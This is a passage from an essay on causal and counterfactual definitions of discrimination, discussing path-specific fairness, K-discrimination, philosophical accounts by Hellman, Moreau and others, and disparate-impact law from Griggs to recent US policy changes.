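| Through shorter hours to projects | 2 × 2 = 4 | Fair |

Training that helps people finish projects is not objectionable. As Chiappa and Gillam point out about routes of this kind, the later part carries unfairness only because of the earlier arrow from sex to training.

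A woman with 6 days of training and 22 projects scores 18 + 44 − 5 = 57. Her unrecorded factors are U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Correcting the unfair routes gives her 10 days of training, 24 projects and a score of 30 + 48 = 78, so the firm still doesn't promote her. If the analyst corrects every route, she has 26 projects and scores 82, and the firm promotes her. Her promotion therefore depends on the four points in the last row. Someone who thinks that women work shorter hours because they have little choice will class the route through working hours as unfair too.

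Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on the records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, after altering the decisions to favour men. A program that predicted the altered decisions from the department alone was right 67.9 percent of the time, and one that also used sex was right 71.6 percent of the time. Their method, which corrects for the direct effect of sex, was right 67.1 percent of the time, so it removed the bias they had added with little other loss of accuracy. But they simply stated that the effect of sex through choice of department is not unfair. With data on incomes, they removed the effect of sex through marital status and kept its separate effects through education, occupation and working hours. With data on loans, they treated the effect through savings and housing as unfair and the effect through the size and length of the loan as fair.

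### Which Greg?

Lily Hu objects to these classifications in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). She imagines Jamal, a black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly black high school, who applies for a job. The analyst wants to compare him with Greg, the white student he would have been. Greg might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if the analyst adjusts for that school's gap in grades between black and white students, or a 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby if the analyst uses the national gap. All these gaps are facts, so the analyst can't decide which one to use from the facts alone.

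Hu doubts that anyone reasons about racial equality in this way. We call a choice of causal routes right if its results match our view of a fair procedure, and we change it if they don't. In either case, she argues, the moral view came first and the causal calculation added little. She argued similarly in Phenomenal World (2020) that even the line between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous until someone says what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong.

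Hu is right that a causal model can't classify its own routes as fair or unfair, but the promotion example suggests that it can still add something. The equations show that the missing training puts women 16 points behind, more than three times the effect of the committee's five-point penalty, which an observer might have taken for the main problem. A moral view alone couldn't have established that. People can also agree on which routes are unfair before they see the results, and then accept one they didn't expect. But if they can't agree about the shorter hours, the model can only show that four points depend on the answer.

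### A tall machine and a young prison

Simon's case is evidence against the idea that a counterfactual difference is enough for discrimination, but such a difference could still be necessary. In 2023 the philosophers Michele Loi, Francesco Nappo and Eleonora Viganò defended this weaker claim. They hold that a process discriminates against someone only if she would not have received the same treatment with the same probability had she belonged to a different socially important group. They call a process that meets this condition *K-discrimination*. They compare the real world only with "nearby" ones, where race and sex have the same social meaning and effects as now and only the person's group, with whatever follows from it, has changed.

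Two of their examples show how the condition works. In the first, a company brings in machinery that only people at least 1.75 metres tall can operate, and many women lose their jobs. Sex affects height. If the average man is 1.78 metres tall and the average woman 1.65, a woman of average height loses her job but would have kept it as a man of average height, so the condition is met. The authors consider the company's decision wrong in that respect, though they allow it might be right overall, for example if new safety rules required this machinery and no other was available.

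The second example is an imaginary country where age is the only thing that affects whether a released prisoner reoffends, so a parole system decides by age. Suppose it releases 80 percent of prisoners over 40 and 40 percent of the others, and that 60 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men are over 40. It then releases 64 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men. But if a man had been a woman, he would have been the same age and had the same chance of release. Loi, Nappo and Viganò conclude that the system does not discriminate, although it may be unfair in another way.

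They stipulate that sex has nothing to do with the prisoners' ages, which would be hard to believe of a real prison. Sex may well affect whether a court sends a 20-year-old to prison, and so whom the parole system assesses, even though it doesn't affect when a person was born.

Castro's counterexample to counterfactual fairness has this structure. His imaginary bail software, Sundial, flags defendants who are mischievous and know some law, and race affects neither trait. But police patrol only certain schools, so Sundial never assesses a white person who knows any law. It flags innocent black people more often than innocent white people, and Castro calls its use unfair. Loi, Nappo and Viganò reply that this description fits two different cases. If racial bias decided which schools the police patrol, race affects whom Sundial assesses, and the condition is met. If the police chose the schools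 at random, the result is bad luck rather than discrimination.

The reply works because it treats the whole chain of events, including the patrols, as the process that discriminates. The court that bought the software might draw the boundary more narrowly and say that its own part of the chain ignores race. The condition can't settle which view of responsibility is right.

### The wrong Andrea

In their most disputed example, Hans, a sexist employer in Germany, rejects a well-qualified Italian man called Andrea because he assumes from the name that Andrea is a woman. Andrea is a woman's name in Germany but usually a man's name in Italy. Hans would also have rejected Andrea if he had been a woman, so the condition is not met. The authors accept this result. They think Hans wronged Andrea and that his procedure discriminates against women, but that his attempt to discriminate failed in this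 case.

They also consider a German woman called Andrea. She might seem to have no claim either, since Hans would reject a man with the same name. They answer that if she had been a man, her parents would probably have called her something like Markus, so her chances would have been better.

The verdict on the Italian is hard to accept. Hans read an application, took the applicant for a woman and threw it away, exactly as he did with the others. A tester could capture this with a counterfactual about Hans's belief, namely that he would have kept the application if he had believed Andrea was a man. As with the white man whom an employer takes to be black, Weinberger's signal account supports the three philosophers, and Greiner and Rubin's perception account supports Andrea. The case is therefore an argument against using the person's actual group as the variable, but not against a counterfactual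 condition about the decision-maker's beliefs.

European law can also protect people from ethnic discrimination when nobody has mistaken their ethnicity. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres up, out of reach, because it suspected residents of tampering. Elsewhere it put them at 1.70 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who kept a shop in the district and whom the courts did not treat as Roma, complained that she couldn't read her meter. If she had been Roma, her meter would have been just as high. The EU's Court of Justice still held that the race equality directive protects people who are not members of an ethnic group but suffer alongside its members from a measure taken on ethnic grounds. The relevant comparison in her case is with the same district if its residents had not been mostly Roma, where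 the company might have put the meters at the usual height.

### Equal insults and separate carriages

Loi, Nappo and Viganò recognise that an employer may treat two groups equally badly. A Jewish professor whom a university refused to appoint in Nazi Germany would also have been refused if he had been Roma. They require only one other group whose members would have been treated differently, so the professor can still claim discrimination.

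This answer no longer works when the groups that suffer together include everyone. In *Holman v. Indiana* (7th Cir. 2000), a married couple who worked for the state's transport department complained that the same supervisor had pressed each of them for sex and punished them for refusing. The court dismissed their Title VII claims, reasoning that a man who harasses both sexes alike does not treat anyone worse because of sex. The counterfactual condition gives the same result.

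Suppose, however, that another supervisor tells every woman that women are too stupid for promotion, tells every man that men are too lazy for it, and promotes nobody. Each employee would still have been denied promotion if they had been the other sex. Whether sex made a difference depends on how we describe the treatment. It made no difference if the treatment is "no promotion", but it did if the treatment is "an insult to one's sex as the reason for no promotion", because each employee would have received a different insult as a member of the other sex. We can't apply the condition until we decide what counts as the same treatment, and people will probably choose the description that fits what they find objectionable.

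Segregation raises the same problem. If a railway has separate but identical carriages for black and white passengers, a black passenger would have sat in the other carriage had she been white. This meets the counterfactual condition, which requires only a difference, but many definitions of discrimination require worse treatment. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court denied that enforced separation marked black people as inferior, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it held that separate schools are inherently unequal. The disagreement was about whether separating people was itself a way of treating some of them worse, since it was clear in both cases who was separated and why.

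The restriction to nearby worlds matters more when housing is segregated. A tester may ask how a black applicant would have fared if he had been white in the same segregated city, because his address depends partly on his race, but not how he would have fared in a city without segregation. Loi, Nappo and Viganò deliberately exclude the second kind of question, arguing that once distant worlds count, there is no obvious place to stop, and that no individual or firm can be held responsible for the whole structure of a society. They would call that structure unjust, but not discrimination.

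Loi returned to the excluded question with other colleagues in *Evidence Without Injustice*, which compares software that sends police to districts with a long record of crime with a camera system that sends them where it records an offence. The paper tests whether the evidence would still be informative if the background injustice had not occurred. Old crime figures may owe much of their predictive value to that injustice, while a recording of an offence does not. A tester can therefore study hypothetical worlds very different from ours, but she needs a separate moral reason to hold a decision-maker to her findings.

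### What philosophers add to the difference

As a plausible starting point, the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) defines discrimination as disadvantageous differential treatment that is "in some respect caused by" the properties that distinguish two groups. Philosophers disagree about which conditions to add to this definition or remove from it.

In his 2014 book *Born Free and Equal?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says that someone discriminates against a person if he treats her worse than another because she has, or he believes she has, some property that the other lacks. The property must be membership of a *socially salient* group, one that affects how people deal with each other across many areas of life, so treating someone worse because of her earlobes does not count. In addition, either such acts must be common enough to leave the group worse off, or the discriminator must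 act out of hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

His "because" is broader than the but-for test. The thought of someone's group need only be part of the discriminator's motivating reason. This covers the Italian Andrea and the black driver without a licence, whom the manager would have rejected anyway and who has no claim under K-discrimination. It is also enough if the person's group explains the act indirectly, as long as the explanation leads back to people who treated the group worse for such reasons. Lending by address in the valley would count if landlords had driven the group there.

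Deborah Hellman argues that whether discrimination is wrong depends on what the act expresses. She defines discrimination broadly, as treating people differently on the basis of a trait or adopting a policy with a disparate impact, and holds that it is wrong when it demeans people. To demean people, an act must rank them as less worthy by the conventions of the society, and the person or institution responsible must have the power or status to put them down. Her account handles the railway case well, since identical carriages can still demean people. It also explains why the Court of Justice called the practice in Dupnitsa offensive and stigmatising, regardless of who owned the meters.

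Loi, Nappo and Viganò argue that Hellman needs their condition without admitting it. They imagine companies that draw lots between two equally good candidates, a man and a woman, for each top job. After two years, men have won 60 percent of the draws. This is not discrimination, but it would be if someone had rigged the draws for men. They say the only difference is that sex would then have affected the results. The example shows that Hellman must exclude chance, but not that each victim's group membership must have affected her own result, because a company could demean women with a notice in the canteen that every employee reads.

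Eidelson, a legal philosopher, defines discrimination as differential treatment that has a special connection to ascribing a property to some people and not to others. In Andrea's case, the definition depends on Hans ascribing a sex to her, whether or not he is correct. Eidelson is more sceptical about indirect discrimination. He thinks some supposed cases are really direct discrimination, and that others may be morally and legally suspect without being discrimination. If the company bought its tall machinery without thinking about women, he could criticise the purchase without calling it discrimination.

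Sophia Moreau disagrees. In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), she argues that discrimination can be wrong because it subordinates people, because it restricts their freedom to live without constantly weighing others' assumptions about them, or because it denies them something they need to be equals in their society. A neutral rule can do any of these, so on her view the displaced women could have a complaint whatever the company had in mind. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Moreau on Discrimination*, praises her for showing how direct and indirect discrimination can both be wrong.

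A counterfactual test produces evidence relevant to each of these accounts, but the kind of evidence differs. For Lippert-Rasmussen or Eidelson, it helps reveal what the decision-maker was thinking. For Moreau, it helps show what a rule does to people. It is least informative on Hellman's account, because an act may insult people without changing what they get.

### Describing and condemning

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that no definition of discrimination free of moral judgement can succeed. She borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between thin and thick concepts. *Thin* concepts, such as "bad" and "right", express a judgement of an act and almost nothing else about it. *Thick* concepts, such as "cowardly" and "chivalrous", also describe the act, and only people who know a good deal about a society can apply them. She argues that "discriminatory" is thick, and defines discrimination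 as an act or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Detecting it therefore requires an account of what the category consists of and a theory of what is fair given that account. She deliberately leaves the contents of both open.

She illustrates this with an island divided into Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else. When a Royal approaches, other people step off the pavement. A visiting anthropologist could ask whether they would still step off if the walker had no cape or stick. They wouldn't, but this alone tells the anthropologist very little. She might conclude that people were making room on a narrow pavement. To see that the habit debases those who step aside, she has to know what islanders believe about Royals. She would also need that knowledge to follow the island assembly's debate over a bill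 that would make everybody stay on the pavement.

Kohler-Hausmann applies the same reasoning to a white driver who says the police let her off a speeding ticket because she is white. She compares this with saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. The driver's explanation refers to what being white in America consists of, which includes being presumed not to be a criminal. "If I had been black, I would have got a ticket" restates how the police treat the two groups. It becomes a charge of discrimination only with the added claim that the police ought to treat both alike.

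Her critics can answer that people can establish the facts before they judge them. A loyal islander and a rebellious one can agree that people step aside because they recognise a Royal and believe they owe him deference, though the first is proud of this and the second is ashamed. Both know what a Royal is, so they have all the social knowledge that Kohler-Hausmann asks for, and they reach the same finding without sharing a moral theory. Likewise, if a court found that Bethlehem Steel had dismissed Cathy Carson because she was white, a person who approved of the dismissal could accept the finding.

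This answers Kohler-Hausmann's demand for a moral theory better than her demand for an account of the category. She describes a federal case in which the government accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Hispanic drivers. The government's expert had two observers in parked cars record which drivers broke traffic rules and which of them looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the study because the observers had no standard for looking Hispanic, and the government lost. Deputies who pick out Hispanic drivers from a patrol car have no better standard. An expert has to know that deputies apply the category through such impressions before measuring how they use it. This is a fact about the county, and the expert can learn it without deciding how deputies ought to treat drivers.

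Part of the dispute is about what "discrimination" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as contested whether the wrongness of discrimination is a conceptual truth or a substantive moral judgement. On the first view, a minimum voting age does not discriminate against 17-year-olds, because it is justified, while on the second it discriminates justifiably. The second, descriptive usage suits a dispute better, because both sides can agree that a rule treats people differently by age and then argue about whether it should. Kohler-Hausmann's usage has the advantage of preventing an expert from presenting a choice about what to control for as purely technical.

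### Harm without worse treatment

In one branch of the law, complainants can win without showing that anyone treated them worse because of race or sex. It began in the U.S. Supreme Court with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until Title VII took effect in 1965, the company employed black workers only in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina power station. Afterwards, anyone who wanted a better job needed a high-school diploma or passing scores on two general aptitude tests. In that state, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of black men had finished high school. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the lack of intent was no defence, since the company hadn't shown that the requirements were related to doing the jobs. White employees who had never met the requirements were performing well.

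The tall machine has real counterparts. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered Alabama's rule that prison guards must be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41 percent of American women and under 1 percent of men. Alabama said that guards must be strong, but offered no evidence that height and weight measured the strength they need, and the Court pointed out that the state could test strength directly. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of a Greek law that required police recruits of either sex to be at least 1.70 metres tall. Greece could keep the rule only if it was appropriate and necessary for the work. The Court doubted that it was, because some police duties need no great strength and a physical test would exclude fewer women.

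The law and K-discrimination differ on the parole system. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied a statute that follows the EU definition to a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40 percent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The court rejected the Home Office's argument that the complainants had to give the reason. Direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected attribute and the treatment, but indirect discrimination requires one between the rule and the disadvantage. A complainant would therefore not have to show that sex affects anything to challenge an age-based parole rule that released fewer men, and the authority would have to justify the rule.

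So a court that finds indirect discrimination has not necessarily found that the complainant's own race or sex made a difference. Justification also plays the same role as the fair routes in Chiappa and Gillam. Simon might show that the Spanish test excludes far more non-Hispanic than Hispanic applicants, and the company would reply that interns have to speak Spanish.

American constitutional law is narrower. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone who challenges a neutral government policy under the Equal Protection Clause has had to prove intent to discriminate, which McCleskey failed to do. Kohler-Hausmann calls this formula circular because it defines discrimination as discriminatory effect plus discriminatory intent.

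Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on statutes and regulations, and the federal government has been withdrawing its support for such claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints under Title VII, moved to close its pending cases that rested on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private people cannot sue under such rules, so their enforcement had depended on the government. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations too.

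An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII's disparate-impact provision, but they have to find their own lawyers and statisticians. A case like *Griggs* needs figures on a whole workforce, which one rejected applicant seldom has. In the European Union, no single government could lawfully make the same retreat, because the race equality directive requires every member state to prohibit indirect discrimination, and the governments would have to agree unanimously to change it.
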